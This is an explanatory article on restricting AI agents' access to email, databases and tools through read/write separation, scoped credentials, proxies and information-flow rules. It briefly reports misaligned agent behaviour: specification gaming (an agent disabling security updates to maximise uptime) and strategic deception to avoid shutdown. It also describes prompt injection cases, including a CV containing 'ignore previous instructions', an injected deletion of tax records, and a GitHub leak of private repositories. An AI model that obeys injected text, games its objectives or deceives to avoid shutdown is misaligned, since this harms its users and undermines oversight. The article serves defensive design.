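# Read/write separation and time-limited access for AI agents in email, databases and control systems

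## What an AI agent's access consists of

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing tools, calling them and seeing the results. A tool is a function such as "search mail" or "run query". Agents already send email, make bookings and buy things. They also increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together. How much good or harm an agent can do depends on its access, meaning the rights that a mail server, database or industrial control system recognises for requests made in the agent's name.

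Two techniques from ordinary computer security limit that access. Read/write separation lets an agent read information from a system but not change the system or cause effects outside it. Time-limited access makes an agent's rights expire, so it holds them only as long as a task needs them. Both techniques act on the chain of software that carries a request from the model to the system it affects.

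### From a request to an effect

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The host software, which runs the model, has already placed a list of tool definitions in the model's context, the text from which the model works. The model produces a short structured text that names a tool, "list issues", and gives the repository as its argument. This text has no effect outside the model until the host software acts on it. The host software reads the text, may check it against rules, and runs the tool. The tool sends GitHub a request with a credential, which is a key, password or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to act. GitHub checks that the credential is genuine (authentication) and that it covers this operation on this repository (authorization), then returns either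 the issues or an error. The host software adds the response to the model's context, and the model chooses its next call.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, stresses that a model's choice of a tool does not authorize its use. Something other than the model has to decide whether to allow it.

Much of that decision is made before the task begins, when someone creates the token and sets its scope, meaning the operations and resources it is valid for. A decision to give an agent one or more permissions is called a grant, and grants are often far wider than the job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. With a classic personal access token that has the "repo" scope, the agent gets roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can write,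 and it can use them on any repository the user can access. Summarising the issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

### Effective authority

Parkinson and colleagues use "permission" to mean an authorised operation on a resource, which can be written as a pair (*o*, *r*). For example, "read issues, repository A" and "write code, repository A" are separate permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder used the contrast between reading and writing to illustrate the word "permission" in the glossary of their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

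An agent's effective authority at time *t* is then a set of pairs:

*A*(*t*) = { (*o*, *r*) : the agent can cause the deployment to perform *o* on *r* at time *t* }

The set includes everything the agent can cause, either directly or through any credential or tool server (a program that offers tools to agents) within its reach. If an agent with a read-only token can also run commands on a laptop where an administrator's key is stored in a file, its effective authority includes the administrator's. In the GitHub example, if the token covers 50 repositories and every tool works on each of them, *A*(*t*) contains about 2,000 pairs, but producing the summary requires only two.

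An agent's access also changes over time. It shrinks when a token expires and grows when someone connects another tool. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent that an organisation approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code.

An administrator can list the permissions she has issued, but listing *A*(*t*) is much harder, and Parkinson and colleagues consider it an open research question. Tools may contain their own credentials, and tool servers may retain tokens from earlier work. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds two less direct routes. An agent may be able to approve someone else's access to a sensitive file that it cannot open itself, and it may be able to influence what other agents do. Saltzer and Schroeder had already encountered this difficulty with human users. Determining whether a person could reach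 a file also requires checking whether that person may change the file's access rules, who may change the right to change them, and so on.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard rule for how large the set should be also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main concern was accidents rather than attacks, since a program with few rights does little damage when it goes wrong. They added that when someone misuses a right, investigators have fewer programs to examine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this rule, known as least privilege, its Principle 1 and adds that an agent's scope should change with its current task.

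A program can hold access rights for good reason and still use them for the wrong person. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory that also held the billing records, so engineers had given it permission to write files there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

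The compiler had the right to access that file, but the user did not. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the licence. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and its user's, and could not specify which one applied to a given file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user must then pass the compiler a right to the file along with its name, which a user with no right to the billing file cannot do.

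Surapani and colleagues describe a modern version of this problem. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message, from a stranger, contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It has identified its caller correctly, but cannot detect that the request began in a stranger's email. Tymshare's engineers could have found every place where the compiler accepted a file name, whereas an agent may pick up a stray request from any sentence it reads.

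### Three sources of harm

The invoice agent did harm because somebody manipulated it. Agents can also do harm without being manipulated, by making mistakes or pursuing their own aims.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe misreading human intent as a common risk, especially when the task is ambiguous. They also note that language models fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible but made-up information. An agent with permission to delete records can act on that information and delete them by mistake.

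The invoice case is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in an email, web page or record and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a command in his CV to ignore previous instructions and approve him for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt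 injection may never have a complete fix.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, add that filtering is awkward even in principle because useful agents have to take some direction from what they read. Agents learn from documentation how to use a tool, and may properly read a second issue because the first depends on it. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove this guidance.

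An agent may also pursue an objective that its owner did not intend. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, treats this risk separately from attacks. It notes that uncompromised models may still threaten a system through specification gaming or misaligned objectives. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. It also mentions strategic deception, such as an agent misrepresenting its actions to avoid shutdown. The line between pursuing an unintended objective and making an honest error is blurred. Whether the uptime agent misunderstood its owner or exploited a loophole, it could disable the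 updates only because it had permission to do so.

### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to write "never delete records" in its prompt. This helps somewhat against honest mistakes, though an agent that misjudges a task can also misjudge whether the rule applies. It is weaker against prompt injection, because the rule and the attacker's text sit in the same context with no firm boundary between them. If the agent is pursuing an aim of its own, the rule works only if the agent chooses to follow it. Training has the same basic weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a model trained never to do something will comply only with some probability that varies with the input, and if a guard is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

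A database rejects every deletion attempted from an account that lacks the right to delete. It checks the credential, the operation and the table, but not why the model made the request, so the same limit applies whether the model made a mistake, was tricked or intended harm. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however sophisticated the agent's reasoning, and predicts that this will hold as agents become more capable.

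That is right about the missing credential, but it leaves out other ways the agent could achieve the same effect. Parkinson and colleagues say their guarantees depend on every route by which the agent can act passing through the component that issues credentials, which they call their most demanding assumption. Greater capability does not help an agent use a right that exists nowhere within its reach, but it may well help the agent find a forgotten key.

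A limit enforced outside the model also doesn't prevent harm that falls within the agent's legitimate rights. An agent allowed to send mail can still send a damaging message. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) propose that owners grant effects (which data may go to whom, how much money the agent may spend) instead of tools. This would reduce the harm an agent could do within its rights, but they have only specified such a system and have not yet measured one in operation. They also claim that authorization, not model alignment, is the control plane for agents. Surapani and colleagues take a more moderate position, which seems better founded. They hold that training reduces how often a model proposes a forbidden action, and that the outside check determines what happens when it does. For the remaining risk, David C advises assuming the worst an attacker could do with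 direct use of the agent's tools. He also advises lowering the agent's privileges, while it processes someone's text, to those of the person who wrote it.

"Outside" can mean several places. A check in the host software can use information about the user's task and the agent's earlier steps, but the agent may find a way to call tools without going through it. A check at the target system is much harder to avoid, but usually it can only identify who holds the credential. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at more than one point.

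### Five levels at which access can narrow

Removing a tool altogether is the bluntest way to reduce an agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels of restriction. The table applies them to the agent that summarises invoices.

| Level | What the limit settles | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | Mail search and mail reading; no sending, no payments |
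| Invocation | Whether the current step requires this tool | No further mail searches once it has all the invoices |
| Argument | Which object, recipient, query, path or amount | Only this month's messages in the accounts folder |
| Data | How much of the result returns to the model | Supplier, date and total, without bank details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | The figures to add up, and no mailbox access |

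Many owners stop at the first row, which leaves each remaining tool unrestricted. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes privilege management in current agents as limited and fine-grained control as uncommon. The last row is easy to get wrong even with careful limits elsewhere, because limiting each agent does not limit the task as a whole. In Wei and Xiong's example, two agents that each have permission to make one purchase will make two between them.

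Calls that are permissible separately can disclose confidential information when combined. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but reading the file and then emailing its contents would disclose it. Checking each call separately would allow both. Catching the combination requires tracking what the agent has already read.

### Why agents are harder to scope than ordinary programs

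All of this assumes that someone knows what the job requires, which is usually true of ordinary software. An Android app has a developer, a more or less fixed purpose and code that an analyst can inspect, so the developer can declare at installation which permissions it needs and others can check whether it needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a browser agent told to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent should be able to open that issue on GitLab, a code-hosting service, and write in the comment box, but it should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs the right to comment. The owner can wipe the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is secure but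 discards what the agent has learned. Otherwise the system must choose new rights while untrusted text is still in the context.

The sentence does not settle the matter either, because the agent decides how to carry it out. Wei and Xiong describe two plans for the same report: the agent either drafts it locally from approved records or sends those records to a hosted analysis service. An owner who grants only the access the second plan needs has followed least privilege, but has still permitted a disclosure that the report didn't require. Wei and Xiong conclude that least privilege should be applied to the whole plan rather than to each call. Agents do not reliably choose the plan that needs less access on their own. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

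A single permanent grant of permissions cannot fit a general-purpose agent well, because the access it needs changes from task to task. The coding assistant needs only read access to summarise the issues. If the programmer then asks it to fix a failing build, it needs write access to the code, and the next task that afternoon may concern a different repository. Methods exist for working out permissions task by task.

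## Separating the right to read from the right to write

An administrator can tell in advance that a coding assistant needs to change a repository to fix its failing build, but not to summarise its issues. If the assistant has only read access while it summarises, it cannot damage the code by mistake, and nobody can trick it into doing so. This requires someone to classify the system's operations as reads or writes, and software to block the writes.

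### How platforms sort operations

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, sorts the operations in its services into five access levels. The definitions below come from its *Access levels in policy summaries*.

| Level | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Seeing that a resource exists, but not its contents | Listing the files in a storage bucket |
| Read | Seeing a resource's contents and attributes | Downloading a file |
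| Tagging | Changing only the tags attached to a resource | Tagging a role |
| Write | Creating, modifying or deleting resources | Uploading a file, deleting a bucket |
| Permissions management | Controlling who has access | Changing a bucket's access policy |

The levels depend on what an operation can do, regardless of its name. AWS classifies creating a role as Write, even though the operation can also attach tags to the role, because it does more than tag. Some operations have two levels. In the list for its identity service, AWS marks detaching an access policy from a role as both Write and Permissions management.

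GitHub bases its permission levels on the job a person does. It once had only three: read, write and admin. GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019), which announced two more, explains that a volunteer who helped sort bug reports had needed full permission to modify the project's source code. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* now lists five roles, from least to most access: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Someone with the Triage role can label, close and reopen anyone's issues but cannot change the code. Write adds the right to change code, and Maintain adds control of some repository settings. Only an Admin can delete an issue or the repository itself.

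GitHub's Read role allows some kinds of writing. Its holders can open issues, comment on discussions, submit reviews of proposed code changes and edit the wiki of a public repository. This is sensible for human contributors, who need to report bugs. But an agent with the same role can publish text where strangers will see it, so an owner who wants an agent that only reads has to check which actions the role allows.

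### Why "write" covers too much

AWS classifies both uploading a file and deleting a bucket as Write operations, but an owner can recover from an upload far more easily than from a deletion. It therefore helps to divide an agent's write operations into at least five kinds.

Appending adds something, such as a comment or a database row, and leaves what was there before. Overwriting replaces the old value and deleting removes it, and in both cases the value is lost unless the system keeps earlier versions or backups. Sending delivers something to somebody else, which the owner's backups cannot undo. Changing permissions alters what the agent or others can do, so an agent with this right may be able to give itself the other four. AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor any policy that includes permissions management.

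Even when an owner can cancel an operation, some of its effects may remain. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. In another example, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds, but the agent has no tool call that can reverse what the supplier did.

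Trofimov and Novikov also argue against ranking operations on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. Adding one to a counter is easy to reverse, but doing it twice gives the wrong total. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after someone else's edit. If a payment goes through but the acknowledgement is lost, an agent that tries again may pay the invoice twice without exceeding its rights.

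A coarser grading is still useful for deciding which tools need an extra check. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use three grades. Searching, reading and summarising are low risk. Creating a draft, moving a file or updating a calendar event is medium risk, because the change affects the user's own data and the user can reverse it. Sending, deleting, sharing and paying are high risk. Their software gives these grades penalties of 0, 1 and 4 when it compares ways of reaching a goal, so it prefers two medium-risk steps to one high-risk step. When two annotators disagreed about a grade, for example over a calendar update that could move a legal deadline, Iyer and Babu used the higher one. They acknowledge that grading tools one at a time misses the risk of combining them.

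### Labels that inform but do not enforce

An agent usually reaches these operations through tools that someone else wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to such tools. Since March 2025, a tool server has been able to attach four labels to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. By default, a host should assume that an unlabelled tool can write, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world.

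All four labels are hints written by the server's author, and the protocol cannot check them, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete the user's files. When the project first discussed the idea, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. The project eventually settled on a compromise in its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, this makes an unknown server's labels useful only as a reason to ask the user for approval. The host loses little by asking before it runs a tool marked destructive, but if it skips the question because a tool is marked read-only, the tool may change or delete data anyway.

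Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers from a random sample and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools were unlabelled. Servers tended to have labels on all of their tools or on none. Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on reachable remote servers in July 2026. Of these, 74.0% had at least one label, but one publisher, which labelled every tool, accounted for 45.0% of the total. Without that publisher, the labelled share fell to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labelled as destructive.

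Hosts make little use of the labels that do exist. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 of them toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the host required approval either for every such call or for none. An estimated 90% of destructive tools also run without any confirmation on the server's side. One server's tool for deleting an entire database asks the user for confirmation if the host can pass on the request, and otherwise goes ahead. Four hosts named in the paper, including the coding agent Cline, neither pass on such requests nor ask for confirmation themselves.

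Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools in their sample with the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of pairs had no enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for approval before using any tool not labelled as safe, as the protocol's defaults imply. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools wrongly labelled as harmless. The change would also interrupt users more often. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs that trigger an approval request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

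Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when nothing intervenes. A user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft", and the list contained an injected instruction to delete the tax records as well. Four of five low-cost models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. In some runs the server required a confirmation flag, but this gave little protection because the model could set the flag itself. The models often set it even when the injected text had not mentioned it, and 127 of 169 such attempts succeeded.

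### Enforcing the split in the credential, the tool list or a proxy

Credentials enforce the split most firmly. If a GitHub token carries only read access, GitHub rejects any attempt to use it to change the code, whether the request comes from an official tool, a script the agent wrote or a program that stole the token. The owner therefore doesn't have to trust the host software or the tool's author. However, the service decides which permissions can be separated. If a platform offers a single permission for saving and sending drafts, no credential can allow one without the other. Mail services differ on this.

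A more flexible method is for the host or server to leave the tools that write out of the tool list. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's credential permits, which also keeps the model from attempting calls that would fail. GitHub's read-only mode for its tools works similarly, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to the MCP project.

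Iyer and Babu change the list of tools during the task. Their software reveals a high-risk tool only when the task has reached a point that requires it and the system holds trusted evidence of authorisation. An agent answering an email, for example, cannot see the sending tool until the system has confirmed the recipient. On their benchmark, this stopped every injected call aimed at a high-risk tool without preventing the tasks that needed one, and tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. For the method to work, the host must reject calls to unlisted tools, since a model can name a tool it has not been shown. The evidence must also come from a source that an attacker cannot write to. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge the authorisation, the protection failed. The method also does not prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation.

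The third option is a proxy, a program that all calls pass through on their way to the tool servers. Dumbris (2026), in *Deep Dive*, describes one that uses the MCP labels to sort calls into reads, writes and destructive calls, each with its own permission. A proxy can apply the same policy to servers from many suppliers and can inspect a call's arguments as well as its name. The July 2026 specification makes inspection easier. A server can mark arguments, such as the region where a query will run, and the client then copies them into message headers that a proxy can read directly.

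But a proxy has to determine what each call does. If it relies on labels, it can misclassify calls whose labels are wrong or missing. A general tool such as "run query" may read or write depending on the text of the query, so the proxy must interpret that text correctly. By contrast, if the agent's database account has no write rights, the database rejects any change however the query is worded. A proxy also protects only the traffic that goes through it. It is therefore sensible to put the coarse limit in the credential, where the agent cannot get round it, and to use the tool list or proxy for distinctions that the credential cannot express.

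### Chrome's origin sets

All three methods are hard to apply to web browsing, because a website does not provide a list of its operations. The browser treats a click on "next page" and a click on "buy now" as the same action. In December 2025 Google published a design for Chrome's Gemini agent that separates reading from writing by website. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design in terms of origins, the units browsers use to keep websites apart. Normally a script from one origin cannot read data from another. An agent that works across several sites while the user is logged in to all of them could undo that protection.

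Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at an online grocer. The planning model proposes origins to use, and a separate gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task. The gating function sees no web content, so text on a page cannot influence it directly. It is designed to sort the relevant origins into a read-only set and a read-writable set. The recipe site goes into the read-only set, so the model may receive its content. The grocer goes into the read-writable set, so the agent may also click and type there.

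The browser then enforces the sets. If the recipe page contains an embedded frame from an advertiser outside the readable set, the model never receives the frame's content. If a reader's comment on the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's bank account, the browser blocks the attempt because the bank is in neither set. An instruction to post the user's address on the recipe site also fails, because the agent cannot type there.

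Some tasks require a site that nobody foresaw. When the planner proposes opening a new origin, a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic checks its relevance before Chrome adds it and loads the page. The critic is a second model that receives only a description of the proposed action. Chrome applies the same check when a page automatically redirects the agent. Web addresses that the model composes can carry private information to whoever runs the site, so a fixed rule, with no model involved, restricts them to known public addresses.

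An injected instruction can still affect the sites that the task needs. It might make the agent add an expensive item to the basket, so the agent is also meant to pause for the user before a purchase, a payment or a message. Information can also flow from any readable site to any writable one, so the design reduces the number of ways data can leak but doesn't eliminate them. Unlike the rule for addresses, the critic's judgement of relevance comes from a model and can be wrong.

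Parker writes that the first version Google released tracked only the read-writable set. Chrome needs both a read-only set and a read-writable set to let the agent read a site without clicking or typing on it. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described Chrome as limiting the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not mention a separate read-only set. Since the first release, Google has therefore confirmed the principle of limiting which origins the agent can access, but not the split between the two sets.

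### Separating the component that reads from the one that acts

Chrome's critic is hard to trick because it never reads the web page. Other designs apply the same idea to the whole agent, using one component to read text from strangers and another to choose what to do.

In a plan-then-execute design, a planner writes the full list of steps before the agent reads anything from outside, and an executor carries them out. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, explain that an injected instruction cannot add a step because the plan is already written. They recommend giving the executor only the tool that its current step requires. If step one is a calculation and step two an email, the executor cannot send email during step one.

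The design protects the plan but not the data passing through it. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that finds a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website cannot change these steps but can put a fraudulent message into the text that the agent sends. The design also works less well when the second step depends on what the first one finds, as when one bug report refers to another. The planner must then either guess or plan again after reading, and planning again with the outside text in view restores some of that text's influence.

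A dual-model design never shows outside text to the planner. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns only data in a fixed format. For the invoice agent, the quarantined model would return a supplier, a date and a total. The format has no field for an injected payment request, though the total may still be false. Each field that accepts free text weakens the protection.

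CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's critic, combines the two approaches. One model turns the user's request into a short program, a second model with no access to tools extracts values from untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the program. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks that record before using the value in a tool call. It can then allow an agent to email a document to its owner but block the agent from sending the same document to an address found in a stranger's message.

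Such separation can make agents less useful. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model and has a central model divide up the work. Task success was up to 34% lower than with an unprotected agent, and on tasks that needed several tools, the system raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases. Ji and colleagues also successfully attacked it by planting text in advance in a database from which it retrieves information.

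Their own system, SEAgent, tracks the flow of information without splitting the agent into isolated parts. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database, and fixed rules block certain paths between them or refer the decision to the user. SEAgent had a 0% attack success rate on the benchmarks they used and completed as many tasks as the unprotected agent. This suggests that much of the loss came from the way IsolateGPT isolates its parts rather than from security itself. However, the figures come from SEAgent's developers and rest on the assumptions that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents exceed their rights only when an attacker prompts them. They therefore provide no evidence about an agent that pursues its own aims.

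### Why read-only access is not harmless

Some operations that count as reads also change something. Opening an email can mark it as read, and its owner may then overlook it. AWS's Read category includes an operation that creates a report on an account's credentials. These side effects are usually small, and an owner can find them by testing.

Outgoing requests are a more serious problem. To fetch a web page, an agent has to send the page's address to the site's server. If injected text causes the agent to add a customer's name to the end of that address, whoever runs the server receives the name. A page-fetching tool can therefore be accurately labeled read-only, because it changes nothing, and still send data out. A search engine query can send data out in the same way.

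Reading is also how secrets and hostile instructions get into an agent's context. In June 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, look up the data and send it away. The Model Context Protocol project points out that the danger comes from the session as a whole and not from any one tool. Whether a tool for searching email is safe therefore depends on what else the agent can do. Researchers have demonstrated the danger with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

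Meta turned a similar observation into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. As Parkinson and colleagues formalise it, the rule lets a session combine any two of untrusted input (*U*), sensitive data (*S*) and an external or state-changing channel (*X*), but not all three. The third property is broader than the one in Willison's trifecta because it includes changing a system's state as well as communicating. The rule therefore covers a deletion caused by injected instructions, which the trifecta leaves out.

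| Properties | Example of an agent | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers questions from a fixed public manual | Wrong answers |
| *U* | Summarises saved copies of public web pages | An attacker distorts the summary |
| *S* | Searches payroll records for an accountant | Wrong answers about people's pay |
| *X* | Publishes notices that staff have written | It publishes the wrong notice |
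| *U*, *S* | Reads a mailbox and reports only to its owner | An attacker misleads the owner, but has no way to extract the mail |
| *U*, *X* | Reads strangers' bug reports and edits public code | An attacker damages the code, but finds no secrets to steal |
| *S*, *X* | Updates payroll from figures that staff entered | The agent corrupts or discloses records without any attacker |
| *U*, *S*, *X* | Reads strangers' bug reports and private code, and posts in public | An attacker has the agent publish the private code |

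The second example specifies saved copies because fetching live pages means sending requests, which would give the agent the third property too. This is easy to overlook, and Parkinson and colleagues warn that wrongly labelling a tool as having no external channel would let the forbidden combination through. Deciding what counts as sensitive is even harder, and they suggest that sensitivity may be a matter of degree.

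The rule is aimed at data theft and other harm by prompt injection, but the table also shows that two of the combinations it permits still allow serious damage. With *U* and *X*, an attacker can vandalise whatever the agent can change. With *S* and *X*, an agent that misreads its task, or has an objective its owner did not intend, can alter or disclose sensitive records even without an attacker. Preventing these harms requires withholding particular writes.

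The GitHub case from the previous section combined *U*, *S* and *X*. Parkinson and colleagues cite a May 2025 report by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The public text supplied *U*. The broad token supplied *S* and *X* because it let the agent read and write in every repository the user could access. The agent did not have to bypass GitHub's permission checks, because the token permitted these actions.

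Parkinson and colleagues note that a read-only token for the one repository would have prevented this attack by removing both the agent's access to private data and its means of publishing. A read-only token for all the repositories would have protected less. It would have stopped the agent from publishing through GitHub, but private code would still have entered the agent's context and could have been leaked through a tool for fetching web pages.

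The idea of restricting what a program may write according to what it has read is about fifty years old. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the American research organisation MITRE, published a model of security for military computers. It gives each program *s* and each file *o* a level *L*, such as unclassified, secret or top secret, and applies two rules:

*s* may read *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*)

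*s* may write to *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*o*)

The first rule stops a program from reading files above its level. The second, the rule against writing down, stops a program that can read secrets from copying them into a less secret file. It was meant to contain programs with hidden hostile code that a cleared user runs unknowingly. The computer need not detect the hostile code, because it blocks every such copy. An agent following an injected instruction is in much the same position as such a program. If private repositories ranked above public ones, the rule would have let the agent read the private code but then stopped it from posting in public.

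Bell and LaPadula were concerned with secrecy, and their second rule allows a program to write to files above its own level. On its own, the rule would not stop an agent that had read a stranger's message from altering confidential records. It can also block legitimate work, such as moving a programmer's private code into a public repository, which counts as writing down. The proposal by Parkinson and colleagues has the same problem, because a session that has handled both untrusted text and private data may not write publicly. They would require either that the owner approve each exception or that a trusted mechanism clean the material and pass it to a separate session.

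## Access to email

A mailbox holds private data and accepts text from anyone who knows its address. An agent that reads one therefore already has two of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The harm it can do depends largely on which other mail operations its owner allows.

### Mail operations and the permissions that cover them

Programs access Gmail through the Gmail API and Microsoft 365 mailboxes through Microsoft Graph, each of which has its own permissions. The table gives the narrowest permission for each operation, based on the current lists from Google and Microsoft.

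| Operation | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| List headers | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic |
| Read message text | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Label a message | gmail.modify, which also reads, drafts and sends | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Save a draft | gmail.compose, which also sends | Mail.ReadWrite, which cannot send |
| Send inside the organisation | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| Send outside the organisation | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
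| Delete | gmail.modify (to the trash) or the full-access scope (permanently) | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Create forwarding rules | gmail.settings.basic, which covers filters | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite |

Some Gmail scope names are misleading. According to EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, gmail.labels lets an agent create, rename and delete labels, but not put them on messages. That requires gmail.modify, and a similar table from Nylas, a company that connects software to mailboxes, confirms this.

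Neither provider distinguishes between messages to colleagues and messages to strangers, and neither offers a permission limited to certain senders or subjects. Google sorts its scopes into tiers that determine how closely it reviews the apps requesting them, but these tiers are a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do. Reading mail is in the strictest tier and sending it is in the middle one, presumably because the reviews are mainly about privacy.

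Microsoft has delegated and application permissions for email. A delegated permission covers the signed-in user's mail. An application permission works with nobody signed in and covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it to named ones. An agent with Mail.Send as an unrestricted application permission can send mail as any employee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of an overly broad permission.

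Write access can also let an agent alter old messages. A program with the Mail.ReadWrite permission can currently change the subject, text and recipients of mail that has already arrived, so it could replace the account number in a supplier's invoice. Microsoft will start blocking such changes on 31 December 2026, according to its *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). Programs that need to make them will require a new Mail-Advanced permission, which an administrator must approve.

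Forwarding rules are especially risky because they keep working after the agent has stopped. An agent with the MailboxSettings.ReadWrite permission can create a rule that makes the mail server forward every new message to another address, even though Microsoft notes that the permission does not include sending mail. Administrators can reduce this risk by blocking automatic forwarding to addresses outside the organisation.

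### Drafting without sending

An assistant that prepares replies for a person to check needs to save drafts but not send them. Microsoft Graph has separate permissions for the two, so an agent with Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send can save a draft, and Graph will reject any attempt to send it. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for a tool server that connects agents to Outlook, describes this arrangement, in which the server creates drafts and the user decides in Outlook whether to send them.

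The drawback is that Mail.ReadWrite also lets the agent edit and delete messages. In *Mail.Write permission granularity* (2021), a developer posting as poiuytrez asked Microsoft for a narrower permission to create messages. Unique states in its documentation that no narrower permission exists for what its server does.

Gmail has no draft-only scope. Google describes gmail.compose as "Manage drafts and send emails", and gmail.modify also allows sending. An owner who wants a draft-only agent in Gmail therefore has to add the limit outside Google's permission system.

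A proxy can limit an agent to saving drafts in Gmail by holding the Gmail token and offering the agent only that operation. The agent must have no way to obtain the token, because anyone who has it can send mail. This guarantee is weaker than Microsoft Graph's because it depends on the proxy's code being correct and on nobody later adding a function that sends mail.

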